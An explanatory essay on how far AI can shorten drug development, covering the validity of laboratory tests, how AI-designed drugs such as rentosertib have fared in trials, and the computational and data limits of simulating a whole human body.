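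Researchers who study ageing might not have to wait decades either, because they could first test drugs in very old people. About a fifth of people in their early nineties die each year. The risk of death doubles roughly every eight years, so a drug that made them biologically two and a half years younger should cut their death rate by about a fifth. A one-year trial with 3,500 people could detect that drop if the drug worked immediately. Ten such trials, run at once on different drugs, could begin to show whether the drugs that most improve the reading on an ageing clock also prevent the most deaths. At least some of the drugs would have to work, since ten failures would reveal almost nothing about the clock. Researchers would still have to find out whether a clock that predicts a drug's effect at age 92 also predicts its effect in people who start taking it at 50.

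## How well laboratory tests predict patients, and what AI-designed drugs show

Researchers measure surrogate endpoints in people, but laboratory tests use cells and animals, which are poor substitutes for patients. About nine in ten drugs that pass these tests and enter human trials never reach the market. If AI could choose drugs that work, each trial would still take time, but researchers would need far fewer trials.

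Companies have already become much better at making and testing candidate drugs. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, quote estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold over the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, halved about every nine years, a nearly hundredfold drop over the whole period. Jack Scannell and others named this trend *Eroom's law* in 2012. The name spells "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

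The decline in productivity may have stopped. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, some measures have risen since 2010, though modestly compared with the earlier fall. Still, Eroom's law is a reason to doubt that AI will speed up medicine mainly by producing more drug candidates, because companies have tried that for decades.

### Better tests or more candidates

Scannell and Bosley think the quality of the tests explains much of the decline. They define a test's *predictive validity* as the correlation between candidates' scores on the test and their results on a more definitive measure, ultimately in patients. A test with a correlation of 1 ranks candidates perfectly, and one with a correlation of 0 is no better than choosing at random.

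Suppose a company tests many compounds and develops the one with the highest score. If scores and benefits both follow a bell curve, then

expected benefit of the chosen compound = correlation × expected top score

with both measured in standard deviations from the average compound. The expected top score is 2.51 among 100 compounds and 3.85 among 10,000. A test with a correlation of 0.6 therefore finds a compound about 0.6 × 2.51 = 1.5 standard deviations better than average among 100 candidates. A test with a correlation of 0.4 has to search 10,000 to do as well (0.4 × 3.85 = 1.5).

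| Correlation with benefit in patients | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 |

The gap widens as the search gets larger. Researchers would have to screen about 150 million compounds with the weaker test to find one as good as they would get by screening 10,000 with the better test.

Scannell and Bosley measured something slightly different, the share of chosen candidates that turn out to be good enough. They found that raising the correlation by 0.1 often helps more than testing ten times as many candidates. When one candidate in ten was good enough, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for each good one it found, while three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6 needed 70. Adding a second test can make the choice worse if it mostly repeats the first and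 poorly predicts results in patients.

One weakness of the model is that nobody measures most of these correlations directly, so it is hard to say whether a real test's correlation is 0.4 or 0.6. Assuming a bell curve may also make very large searches look better than they are. Among a million compounds, some of the top scorers may owe their scores to a flaw in the test, for example because they stick to the plastic of the dish. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and often got similar results.

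They acknowledge that their explanation of why tests got worse is a hypothesis. When a test predicts patients well, researchers soon find good drugs with it and move on to other diseases, so companies are left with the diseases for which their tests are poor. Drugs that kill bacteria in a dish often kill them in people too, and doctors have had cheap, effective antibiotics for decades. Alzheimer's disease has no test that predicts patients this well, and it remains largely unsolved.

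If this is right, using AI only to design more molecules will do little for those diseases, but using it to develop better tests could help a great deal. Researchers would have to check that a new test is better by comparing its results with results in patients, which already exist for drugs that have been through trials.

### Animals, human tissue and genes

Highly cited animal studies often fail to hold up in people. Hackam and Redelmeier (2006) followed 76 of them and found that randomised trials in people later confirmed 37% and contradicted 18%. The rest had not been tested in such trials. In stroke research, clot-dissolving drugs worked in rabbits and then in people, but hundreds of other treatments did not do the same. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* therefore goes too far in saying there is no evidence that animal results for stroke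 carry over to patients.

Some of the animal and cell results were probably never true. The same review cites estimates that independent laboratories can't reproduce 75 to 90% of preclinical findings from leading journals. Fixing this part of the problem doesn't require new discoveries in biology. AI could spot weak statistics and missing controls in a paper within minutes, and robots could repeat the experiment before anyone built a drug programme on it.

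Ineichen and colleagues (2024) looked at 367 treatments tested in animals. Half reached human studies, but only 5% won approval. When a treatment had been studied in both animals and people, positive results in animals matched positive results in people 86% of the time. Both findings can be true because early human studies are often small, and a treatment can have a real effect that is too weak to be worth selling.

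Animal tests are somewhat better at revealing harm. Olson and colleagues (2000) collected 150 compounds that had poisoned people in trials. Tests in animals had shown damage to the same organ for 71% of them, but tests in rats and mice alone had done so for only 43%.

Tests on human tissue can catch some harms that animal tests miss. Emulate, an American company, sells a chip about the size of a memory stick that holds living human liver cells with fluid flowing past them. Researchers tested the chip on 27 drugs whose effects on the liver were already known. It flagged 87% of the drugs that had harmed patients' livers after passing animal tests, and raised no false alarms. The sample was small, though, and most of the researchers worked for Emulate. A liver chip also can't show whether a drug for another organ works.

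Genetic evidence may be the best predictor of whether a drug will work. If people born with a less active version of a gene rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein has a better chance of preventing it. The consultancy Capgemini says that drugs with strong human genetic evidence are over twice as likely to get from Phase 1 to approval. Minikel and colleagues (2024, *Nature*) put the ratio at 2.6. For targets linked to single-gene diseases, Capgemini says six to seven times, but Minikel and colleagues found 3.7.

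Even with a ratio of 2.6, most drugs fail. If 6% of drugs without genetic evidence succeed, about 16% of drugs with it do. A gene acts from before birth, while a patient may start a drug at 60, after the damage is done. But genetic evidence comes from people rather than animals, and hospitals and biobanks have already collected a huge amount of it, so an AI could use it without starting a new experiment.

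### Safe in monkeys

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men at a London hospital received TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero had designed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It switched on T cells, a type of immune cell, through a protein on their surface called CD28. The volunteers got one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated well.

Within about 90 minutes, the men's immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory chemicals. All six ended up in intensive care with several organs failing. They survived, but one lost all his toes and parts of several fingers.

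Scientists worked out the likely reason four years later. The human T cells that released most of these chemicals carry CD28, but the matching cells in the monkey species TeGenero used have lost it, so the drug had nothing to act on. The usual test on human cells would not have revealed the danger either. When British government scientists dissolved the drug in a dish of human blood cells, little happened. The cells reacted only when they first dried the drug onto the surface of the dish.

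A better scientist might have prevented this. Anyone who suspected that monkey T cells were different from human ones could have checked with a blood sample, probably within a day. In cases like this, greater intelligence could make drugs safer without slow experiments. But the scientist would have had to think of that difference, among the many between monkeys and people, when the animal data showed no sign of a problem.

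The doctors also gave the doses about ten minutes apart, so every volunteer had received the drug before the first became seriously ill. If they had waited a day after the first dose, they would have harmed one man instead of six. Developers of risky drugs now usually wait after the first dose, and they start with much lower doses.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

AI-designed drugs are an obvious test of whether AI can predict patients better than these methods do. The most widely quoted count comes from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), most of them at the consultancy BCG. They found 75 drugs from AI-focused companies that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the sample sizes, which are small:

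| | AI drugs that succeeded | 95% confidence interval | Whole industry, 2000–2018 | Whole industry, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68–97% | 60% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% | 36% | 28% |

The Phase 1 success rate is probably better than average. If nothing else changed, it would raise a drug's chance of approval on entering Phase 1 from 12.5% to about 18%, using the older industry rates. Ten drugs are far too few to estimate the Phase 2 success rate accurately, and the true rate could be half the industry's or twice it.

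Roland reports a newer, lower Phase 1 success rate of 75% for AI-enabled programmes at small companies over the latest three years. He calls their advantage over other programmes at similar companies "tantalizing".

Phase 1 mostly tests whether people tolerate a molecule and how long it stays in the body. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the drug's target helps people with the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI can now design molecules that behave well in the body but can't yet identify which targets matter. Andreas Bender, a specialist in drug-discovery data, and colleagues are less impressed even by the Phase 1 results. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports their point that most AI programmes use well-known targets and familiar chemistry, which are less likely to cause safety problems whoever designs the drug. Comparing AI-designed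 drugs with ordinary drugs against the same targets would help show who is right.

People also disagree about what counts as an AI drug. Jayatunga and colleagues included vaccines, ordinary compounds aimed at targets AI had found, and existing drugs AI had matched to a new disease. Some of those existing drugs had already proved safe in people, which would inflate the Phase 1 success rate. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) says that no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval by October 2026. A separate IntuitionLabs report cites a count from a 2026 cancer conference of 117 AI-enabled drugs, of which 60 had finished Phase 1 and only 8 had finished Phase 2. Jayatunga and colleagues had found ten that had finished Phase 2 more than two years earlier, so the two counts must use different definitions.

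AI drug development already has a Phase 3 success if it includes a cancer vaccine from Moderna and Merck. An algorithm analyses the mutations in each patient's tumour and selects which ones the vaccine should target. Merck has announced that the vaccine, given with an existing drug, met its goals for delaying the cancer's return in a Phase 3 trial. Primack and Rychlewski mention the trial but treat it as a way of making decisions for individual patients, rather than as AI drug development.

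### Rentosertib

The lung-scarring drug in the earlier examples resembles rentosertib, a real drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. In this disease, the lungs scar for no known reason and most patients die within several years. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to analyse data from patients' tissue and pick out an enzyme called TNIK as the target, and another to generate molecules to block it. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that the work from choosing the target to refining the molecule took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years.

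The first volunteers took rentosertib in 2021. In the Phase 2a trial, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients at 21 hospitals in China to one of three dose schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to check safety. Depending on the dose schedule, between 72% and 83% of patients on rentosertib had some side effect, compared with 71% on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

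The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. Existing drugs only slow the loss, so a real gain would be remarkable.

Chance could still explain the difference. Based on the published margins of error, the true difference between the two groups could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 millilitres. The researchers also tried three schedules, which gave them three chances to see a good result. And a 12-week trial can't show whether the benefit lasts for years.

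Two other drugs for the same disease give further reason for caution. Pamrevlumab and zinpentraxin alfa both slowed the loss of lung capacity in Phase 2 trials but then failed in Phase 3. Each Phase 2 trial had more than 100 patients and lasted at least twice as long as rentosertib's.

Insilico announced that the first patient in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial received a dose on 9 September 2026. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug designed with generative AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which means 2029 or 2030.

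Human testing would then have taken eight or nine years, not much less than the median of 10. AI saved about three years at the start. Fiona Marshall, who heads biomedical research at Novartis, thinks it could eventually save five years of discovery on average, but told Fortune (2026) that no algorithm can bypass human safety trials. Rentosertib's history fits that view so far. But waiting for patients' lungs to respond to the drug accounts for little of the time since 2021. Phase 2a patients took it for only 12 weeks each, and nearly two years passed between the first results and the first dose in Phase 3.

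### A likely success and a failure

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is further ahead. In December 2025, the drug company Takeda announced that the pill had worked better than a placebo in two Phase 3 trials. The FDA should decide whether to approve it in early 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used both machine learning and physics-based simulations of how molecules bind, so people disagree about whether AI designed it.

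Whether or not zasocitinib is called AI-designed, its success is weak evidence that AI can predict biology. The drug blocks TYK2, an enzyme that genetic studies had already linked to psoriasis. Other people's trials had shown that blocking TYK2 could help patients, and the FDA approved another TYK2 blocker in 2022. The computers helped Nimbus make a more selective molecule.

Recursion, an American company, tested REC-994 as a treatment for cerebral cavernous malformations, clusters of weak blood vessels in the brain that can bleed. Its scientists switched off a gene linked to the disease in human cells and used machine learning to look for compounds that made the cells look healthy again. REC-994 did so, and it also helped mice. In a trial with 62 patients, it seemed safe, and brain scans after a year suggested that a high dose might shrink the clusters. This apparent benefit disappeared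 when Recursion followed the patients for longer, so the improvement in the cells' appearance had been a poor predictor of the drug's effect in patients. The company dropped the drug in 2025.

AI can also choose the wrong target even when it starts from human data. Verge Genomics used AI on tissue from patients to find a target for the nerve disease ALS, but its drug never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Not every AI-designed molecule does well in Phase 1, either. The software company Schrödinger stopped developing a leukaemia drug, SGR-2921, after two patients died in its first trial.

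These are single cases, and most drugs designed without AI fail too. But the cases fit the pattern in the statistics. AI has done best where people already understood the disease.

### More candidates for the same trials

In October 2026, Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who funds young biotechnology companies, argued that AI will make drug research less productive before it makes it more productive (Pearlman 2026, *The Power of the Gatekeeper*). In his view, AI lets a small team design molecules that once took a large company to design, but the models work best on targets that are already well studied, so companies crowd into the same few targets. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets, and at least 30 targets with more than 30 programmes each.

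All these programmes then need laboratories for safety testing, factories and, above all, patients. Suppose 2,000 people a year with a particular disease are willing to join a Phase 2 trial. At the average of 235 patients per trial, 100 programmes would need 23,500 people, and enrolling them would take almost 12 years. Most of the drugs would also do much the same thing.

Booth expects the problem to get worse for three to five years and then to ease. Drug companies faced a similar problem in the 2000s. Osborne reported in 2001 that the bank Lehman Brothers and the consultancy McKinsey expected the new genome data to give the companies "indigestion". Companies did go on to chase many poorly understood targets, and their productivity kept falling for most of that decade. AI instead draws companies towards targets that are already well understood, but in both cases too many candidates compete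 for too few trials.

Clinical trials are already becoming somewhat crowded. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* estimates that the number of drug candidates roughly doubled in a decade, while approvals stayed near 50 a year. Formation Bio makes money by developing drugs that others discovered, so it has an interest in saying that trials are the bottleneck in drug development.

Booth accepts that patients may gain from the competition, because the best of 100 similar drugs should be better than the best of five. He complains mainly about investors' returns. But patients with other diseases lose if the money and trial staff go to the hundredth drug for psoriasis. Poor laboratory tests also contribute to the crowding. If a test could reliably pick the best ten of the 100 candidates, companies could drop the other 90 before any patient took them.

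### Judging future AI by today's drugs

These results are weaker evidence about very advanced AI than either side tends to assume, partly because they are old. Insilico chose rentosertib's target and designed the molecule before ChatGPT existed, and the drugs with Phase 2 results by 2023 are about as old or older. At the usual pace, a drug designed by the best AI of 2026 would finish Phase 2 in the early 2030s, when AI may be far more capable again.

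The AI in these companies also did a narrow job. David Shaywitz writes in *AI in Drug R&D* (Timmerman Report, 2026) that such systems need plenty of relevant data, a clear goal, and fast, cheap and trustworthy feedback to do well. AlphaFold had all of these because decades of laboratory work had produced the correct shapes of many proteins. None of them is available to the same degree for predicting whether a drug will help patients.

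Shaywitz and his co-authors found that better success rates in Phase 2 would improve drug development more than equal gains elsewhere, yet most AI work happens much earlier. At the newer industry rates, a drug entering Phase 1 has a 6.7% chance of approval. That chance would rise to 14% if every drug passed Phase 1, and to 24% if every drug passed Phase 2 instead.

A system that reasons like a very good scientist might need less data than the models Shaywitz describes. The history of CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's own T cells to attack cancer, suggests how much reasoning could add. According to Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, the first versions killed tumour cells in the laboratory, but small trials, usually with fewer than ten people, showed that in patients the cells recognised the cancer and then quickly died off. Researchers added a second "on" signal, and in a patient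 treated around 2010 the cells multiplied more than a thousandfold.

Teslo uses this to argue that human trials are a source of discovery. But immunologists had known for decades that T cells need two signals, one of which comes through CD28, the protein that TGN1412 acted on. Laboratories had built versions of the therapy with both signals by 2002. A better scientist could have skipped the first version, and some patients would have got a working treatment years earlier. It would have been harder to predict how well the second version would work. Even its designers wrote that they had not expected such a small dose to have a visible effect on the cancer.

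AI could also raise success rates without designing drugs. Abhishaike Mahajan works at Noetik, a company that uses AI to predict which cancer patients will respond to a drug. In *AI After Drug Development*, he argues that good ideas for drugs are rarely scarce and that testing them is the expensive part. He says that 95% of cancer drugs fail and that he would count reducing this to 70% as success, which would mean six times as many working drugs from the same number of trials. He admits that it isn't obvious any of this work has succeeded yet.

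Phase 2 results will show whether AI is getting better at predicting how patients will respond to drugs. If AI drugs passed Phase 2 at twice the current rate of 28%, only about 22 completed programmes would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. To choose those programmes fairly, researchers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an AI drug and exclude drugs whose target someone else has already proved.

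## What a whole-body simulation would require

The ideal replacement for cells and mice would respond exactly as a patient does. A *whole-body simulation* is a computer model of a human body accurate enough to show what an untried treatment would do to it. With one, researchers could give the drug for lung scarring to a million simulated patients and see in an afternoon how well each would be breathing after five years.

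### What its proponents expect

In a 2024 article quoted by Econlib, Kurzweil expects AI to simulate protein complexes (groups of proteins that work together) next, followed by the compartments inside cells, cells, tissues, organs and eventually the whole body. Digital trials would then replace clinical ones, which he calls "expensive, risky, slow and statistically underpowered". He also objects that even a Phase 3 trial probably includes nobody who matches a given patient in genes, lifestyle, other illnesses and other medicines.

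Kurzweil sets no date for whole-body simulation, and he says scientists need to do much more laboratory research to fill in the larger simulations. His forecast for the end of the 2020s covers only some of the data that trials now provide. He also accepts that a simulation might wrongly show a dangerous drug to be safe.

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist who studies ageing, expects *digital twins*, models fitted to one patient's data, to simulate a whole person within five to ten years. In FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, he says this will take petabytes of data and much more computing power than exists today. Companies would still run trials at first, but only on a few patients whose twins had responded to the drug, so a trial would take months or weeks. He thinks people would stop checking a superintelligence's predictions once enough of them had proved right, much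 as passengers learn to trust self-driving cars. The Human Upgrade's *Digital Twins* (2025) summarises a stronger version of his forecast, in which minutes or hours of computing replace years of trials.

Choosing patients well could make trials much smaller. Suppose the lung drug has an effect size of 0.8 in one patient in five and does nothing for the others. Its average effect size is then 0.16, and by the 16/d² rule a trial open to everyone needs about 625 patients per group. A trial limited to the patients who respond needs 25 per group, or 50 in total, and the company would have to examine about 250 people to find them.

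Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, expects less from simulation than either of them. For about 25 years he has wanted to build a *virtual cell*, a model that predicts how a cell responds to a drug or a genetic change. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he says a virtual cell might make experiments 100 times faster, because scientists would search on a computer and use the laboratory only to check what they found. But in *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything (Google DeepMind CEO Interview)* (2026), he says "you wouldn't just trust what the model says" about a drug, which would still need laboratory tests and clinical trials. In the same interview he predicts AI with all the abilities of the human mind by around 2030, so his caution about trials doesn't come from expecting AI to progress slowly.

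### The argument in four premises

To do without trials altogether, all of these have to be true:

1. The body follows laws that a computer can calculate.
2. Computers will be powerful enough, or someone will find a simplification that works.
3. Researchers can measure what the simulation needs to know.
4. People can find out whether the results are right without running the trials that the simulation would replace.

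Few scientists dispute that the body follows computable laws, and this premise is much easier to defend than the others. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that consciousness depends on physics that no computer can reproduce, but hardly anyone thinks this applies to organs such as the lungs or liver. Quantum mechanics makes some events random, but a computer can still calculate their probabilities.

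### Simulating every atom

The most direct method would be to simulate every atom. A person has about 7 × 10^27 of them. Atoms in molecules vibrate so fast that a simulation has to recalculate their positions about once every femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. A year contains about 3 × 10^22 femtoseconds, so simulating one person for one year takes

7 × 10^27 atoms × 3 × 10^22 steps ≈ 2 × 10^50 atom-steps

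Each atom-step takes perhaps 1,000 arithmetic operations, which makes 2 × 10^53 in total. All the world's AI chips together can do roughly 10^22 to 10^23 operations a second. At the higher figure, the simulation would take about 7 × 10^22 years, or five trillion times the age of the universe. It would also leave out most chemical reactions, because the usual shortcuts for simulating atoms don't allow bonds to break.

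Better chips wouldn't help enough, because there is a minimum amount of energy that an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit of information. Even at that minimum, if the computer erased just one bit per operation at room temperature, simulating one patient for a year would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in 19 days.

More chips can't make the simulation fast enough either. Each step starts from the positions the previous step produced, so the 3 × 10^22 steps have to run one after another. The fastest special-purpose machines need about a microsecond per step, even for a tiny sample of molecules. If a future machine needed only a nanosecond, it would still take a million years to simulate one year, so simulating a trial atom by atom would take far longer than running a real one.

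### Larger building blocks

A whole-body simulation would not need to follow every atom, just as engineers can calculate the lift of a wing without following every molecule of air. Hassabis hopes that a virtual cell could treat whole proteins as its smallest parts. He would start with yeast, a complete organism in a single cell. Because some processes in a cell are much faster than others, he suggests linking several simulations that run at different speeds.

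The choice of building block makes an enormous difference to the cost of simulating a person for a year:

| Building block | Number in the body | Length of a step | Operations per block and step | Time at 10^23 operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom | 7 × 10^27 | 1 femtosecond | 1,000 | 7 × 10^22 years |
| Protein | 10^23 | 1 microsecond | 1,000 | 1 billion years |
| Cell | 3.6 × 10^13 | 1 minute | 1 million | 3 minutes |

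The step lengths and operation counts for proteins and cells are guesses, and a realistic cell might need a thousand times as many operations. The simulation would then take about two days, which is still practical. Limited computing power therefore rules out simulating every atom in a body, but not simulating the body in less detail.

Simulating cells takes little computation only because the simulation starts with a rule for how each kind of cell behaves. Someone has to find that rule, either by simulating the molecules inside the cell or by experimenting on cells. A good simplification therefore replaces much of the computation with a need for data.

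The simplification also has to keep every detail that matters. In sickle-cell disease, a change to one amino acid in one protein bends red blood cells out of shape, and the misshapen cells block blood vessels all over the body. A model that treated all red blood cells as identical discs would miss the disease. A drug's effect often depends on details just as small, so a useful simulation would probably calculate atom by atom how the drug binds to its target, then use the result in simpler models of cells and organs.

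### Equations or patterns

There are two ways to write the rules. A *mechanistic model* uses equations for known processes. If the body clears half of the lung drug every six hours, then

level after t hours = starting level × (1/2)^(t/6)

and a sixteenth of the drug remains after a day. The equation also works for doses that nobody has tried, up to the point where the drug overwhelms the liver enzymes that break it down. Beyond that point, the modeller needs a different equation, and has to know that the enzymes can be overwhelmed.

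A *learned model* uses machine learning to infer its rules from data. It can find patterns that no scientist understands, but it has little basis for predicting the effects of a drug unlike any in its data. Many researchers combine learned models with equations, for example by using equations for how a drug spreads through the body and a learned model for how cells respond.

Hassabis cites weather forecasting as a success for learned models. He describes the weather as bordering on chaotic, yet Google DeepMind's models predict it better than traditional physics-based ones. They learned from decades of detailed weather records, whose gaps scientists had filled using the physics-based models. Forecasters also find out within days whether they were right. As Transformer points out, researchers can describe the atmosphere with equations, but nobody can list everything the body contains, let alone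 say what it all does.

### The data that nobody has collected

According to Transformer, "that which has not been measured cannot become training data", and much of what matters in the body is very hard to measure. Scientists usually have to kill the cells in a tumour sample to find out what is in them, so they can't watch the same cell become resistant to a drug. Unutmaz wants petabytes of data, but one petabyte spread over 36 trillion cells is only about 28 bytes per cell, enough for a few words of text. Many cells are alike, so researchers don't need to measure every one, but they do need to know which differences they can ignore.

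The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues in *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, that there is no collection of data on human bodies comparable to the billions of real examples of text, art and music that AI companies used to train their models. He guesses that we have about 0.01% of the data needed to cure ageing. Collecting the rest would require the consent of millions of people.

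AlphaFold is a good reason not to take that percentage too seriously. In McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalls that scientists had worked out only about 150,000 protein structures in 50 years, and that most people thought it would be 10 or 20 years before there was enough data. AlphaFold then predicted 200 million structures after learning from fewer than one-thousandth as many.

But AlphaFold's training examples were solutions to exactly the problem it had to solve, and it could also compare many millions of related protein sequences. The closest equivalent for a trial simulator is a list of drugs with their results in patients. Norstella's sample has 10,954 drug programmes over ten years, and many of those drugs share a target. Most of the detailed patient records are in company archives.

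Jorge Reis-Filho and Chang, who write about AI in medicine, directly tested how far reasoning can make up for missing data by having teams of AI agents revisit 20 important decisions by drug companies, using only the evidence available at the time. The agents improved on some of the decisions but repeated other mistakes because the evidence they needed didn't exist yet. The language models behind the agents might have read how the decisions turned out. That possibility makes the improvements less impressive and the repeated mistakes stronger evidence that reasoning can't fully make up for missing data.

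If Teslo is right that AI needs far more data from human trials, simulation would depend, at least at first, on the experiments it would replace. Companies could collect this data faster by measuring far more in the trials they already run. A trial of 200 patients with weekly blood samples might teach a model more about the body than a trial of 2,000 that records only who died.

### Slow feedback, and the replies to Miller

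Miller also objects that feedback on medical treatments is harder to get. AI companies improved their chatbots by having people rate the answers, which takes seconds, but a treatment for ageing might take decades to rate and could have thousands of possible side effects.

One commenter on the forum suggested faster sources of feedback. A superintelligence could run trillions of experiments on tissue chips, or learn to make the tiny worm *C. elegans* immortal. It could study engineered zebrafish, which get cancer within two to four weeks, and work on the bodies that more than 20,000 people donate to science each year. It might also simulate biology from first principles, starting with atoms and simplifying at each level as weather models do.

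These experiments would be fast, but their results might not apply to people. In 1993, scientists doubled the lifespan of *C. elegans* by changing a single gene, while similar changes in mice have had much smaller effects. Donated bodies could help check how a drug spreads through tissue, but they can't show whether it makes someone live longer. The commenter argued that a superintelligence would meet the computing demands of simulating atoms by greatly increasing computing power and finding more efficient models. By the arithmetic above, only the more efficient models could make the simulation feasible.

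Miller replied that this piles "assumption on top of assumption". The commenter asked him to imagine billions of researchers, each better than any scientist in history, thinking for centuries and running billions of experiments on small animals, and then asked how many biologists would still call a cure for ageing wildly speculative. Nobody in the thread could answer. The commenter thought superintelligence might plausibly find a cure for ageing quickly, but did not think it would cure death quickly and easily.

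Another commenter, whom Miller addresses as Dylan, said that most people define superintelligence as AI that already has such abilities or could soon give them to itself. This definition doesn't establish how long the AI would need. Dylan accepted that slow experiments might be necessary but expected them to take a decade at most. Someone later replied that China would let an AI collect medical data even if Americans objected. That might solve the consent problem, but researchers in China would have to wait just as long to see who lived longer.

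A commenter who agreed with Miller complained that people treat curing death as just another hard problem, like winning a mathematics competition. The commenter argued that intelligence is limited by knowledge, resources and computation. The thread contains little evidence about where those limits lie, and they probably differ a lot between ageing and an infection from which a patient recovers within days.

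### Chaos, and why averages survive it

If small errors in a chaotic system double every day, measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days, because 2^10 is about 1,000. This is a serious problem for predicting exactly what will happen in one body, but it matters much less for predicting the results of a trial, which measures averages.

A simulation can predict averages correctly without predicting the position of each atom. For example, suppose a number x between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced with 4x(1 − x). Two starting values that differ by one part in a billion lead to unrelated values after about 30 steps, but the long-run average is 0.5 for almost every starting value. Similarly, two molecular simulations that start almost identically soon have every atom in a different place, but their results for the temperature and for how tightly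 a drug binds still agree.

| Predictable as an average | Unpredictable in a single case |
|---|---|
| How tightly a drug binds to its target | Where one drug molecule will be in a second |
| How many patients in 10,000 will have a stroke | Which day a particular patient will have one |
| How often a type of tumour becomes resistant | Which cell will mutate first |

Averages stay predictable when there are many roughly independent cases and the rules stay the same. A single mutation in a virus can affect everyone at once, so even the total number of infections in an epidemic can depend on an unpredictable event. Averages also change if doctors start using a better treatment halfway through, and both problems affect real trials too.

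Even a perfect model may only be able to give odds for an individual patient. Reis-Filho and Chang call for models that give a "calibrated" range of possible futures under each treatment. If a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% chance of relapse, about 200 of them relapse. Researchers can check that in a group, but not what would have happened to one patient on a different treatment.

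New measurements can improve a simulation's predictions, just as weather forecasters start each day's forecast from the latest observations. Reis-Filho and Chang describe a study of a fast-growing lung cancer in which the amount of tumour DNA in the blood before treatment didn't show who would respond. After one round of treatment, that amount had fallen by more than half in every patient who responded. A simulation based only on the first blood test would have lacked that information.

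Simulating more patients doesn't correct mistakes in the model. In the trial of the weak lung drug, which saves 50 millilitres of lung capacity a year, the typical random error is about 18 millilitres with 400 patients per group. With a million simulated patients per group, it falls to 0.4 millilitres. But if the model overestimates every drug's benefit by 50 millilitres, a useless drug will look like the weak one, and the result will look extremely certain. Kurzweil is right that simulation could solve the problem of having too few patients. It would also help with rare harms, if the model includes their causes.

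### Replacing the failures or replacing the trials

Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026) describes a less ambitious goal. Eric Xing, co-founder of GenBio AI, and colleagues want to connect models of DNA, proteins, cells, tissues and health into one simulator. Researchers aren't close to a virtual human, according to Axios. For now they aim to weed out weak drug ideas before anyone spends years testing them, and animal studies and clinical trials would remain.

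A simulator could be good at choosing which drugs to test in humans even if it were far too inaccurate to replace trials. Suppose 1,000 drugs are ready for human testing. At Norstella's success rate, 67 would win approval and 933 would fail. A simulator that correctly classified 90% of each group would pass 60 of the 67 and 93 of the 933. Companies would then run trials for 153 drugs instead of 1,000, and 39% would succeed instead of 6.7%.

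If doctors skipped the trials and prescribed every drug that passed the simulation, about 60% of those drugs should have failed. Reducing that share to 5% would require a simulator that passes only about one bad drug in 300, instead of one in ten. The simulator would also wrongly reject seven good drugs, and nobody would find out unless some rejected drugs went into trials anyway.

The less ambitious goal would also address one of Kurzweil's complaints. In Science Friday's *How AI Supercharges Drug Research*, he says that a computer can search through an enormous number of molecules, whereas researchers today put one promising candidate through trials and spend years more on alternatives if it does poorly. A good filter would remove many of those extra rounds, but the drug that finally works would still need its own trial.

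### Checking a simulator on a new kind of drug

Hassabis has outlined how regulators might come to trust simulations. On the podcast 20VC, he said the real change would come after "a few dozen or so" AI drugs had gone through the whole process, according to a Versolexis transcript. (Hvylya quotes him as saying "maybe a dozen or so".) Regulators could then compare the models' predictions with the actual results. Perhaps ten years later, they might let companies skip animal tests or raise doses faster in early trials. He didn't say they would stop requiring human trials.

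A few dozen drugs would allow only a rough check of a simulator's accuracy. If it were right about 12 drugs in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. After 36 in a row, the rate could still be 8%. To show with the same confidence that it lets through fewer than one bad drug in 300, regulators would need to test it on about 900 drugs already known to have failed, and it would have to catch every one.

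Old trials could supply those failures without more waiting. Researchers could hide the results from the simulator and see whether it predicts them. They would have to be sure it hadn't already learned the results, which is difficult with an AI that has read most published research. It would be safest to use unpublished results, or to record predictions for trials still running.

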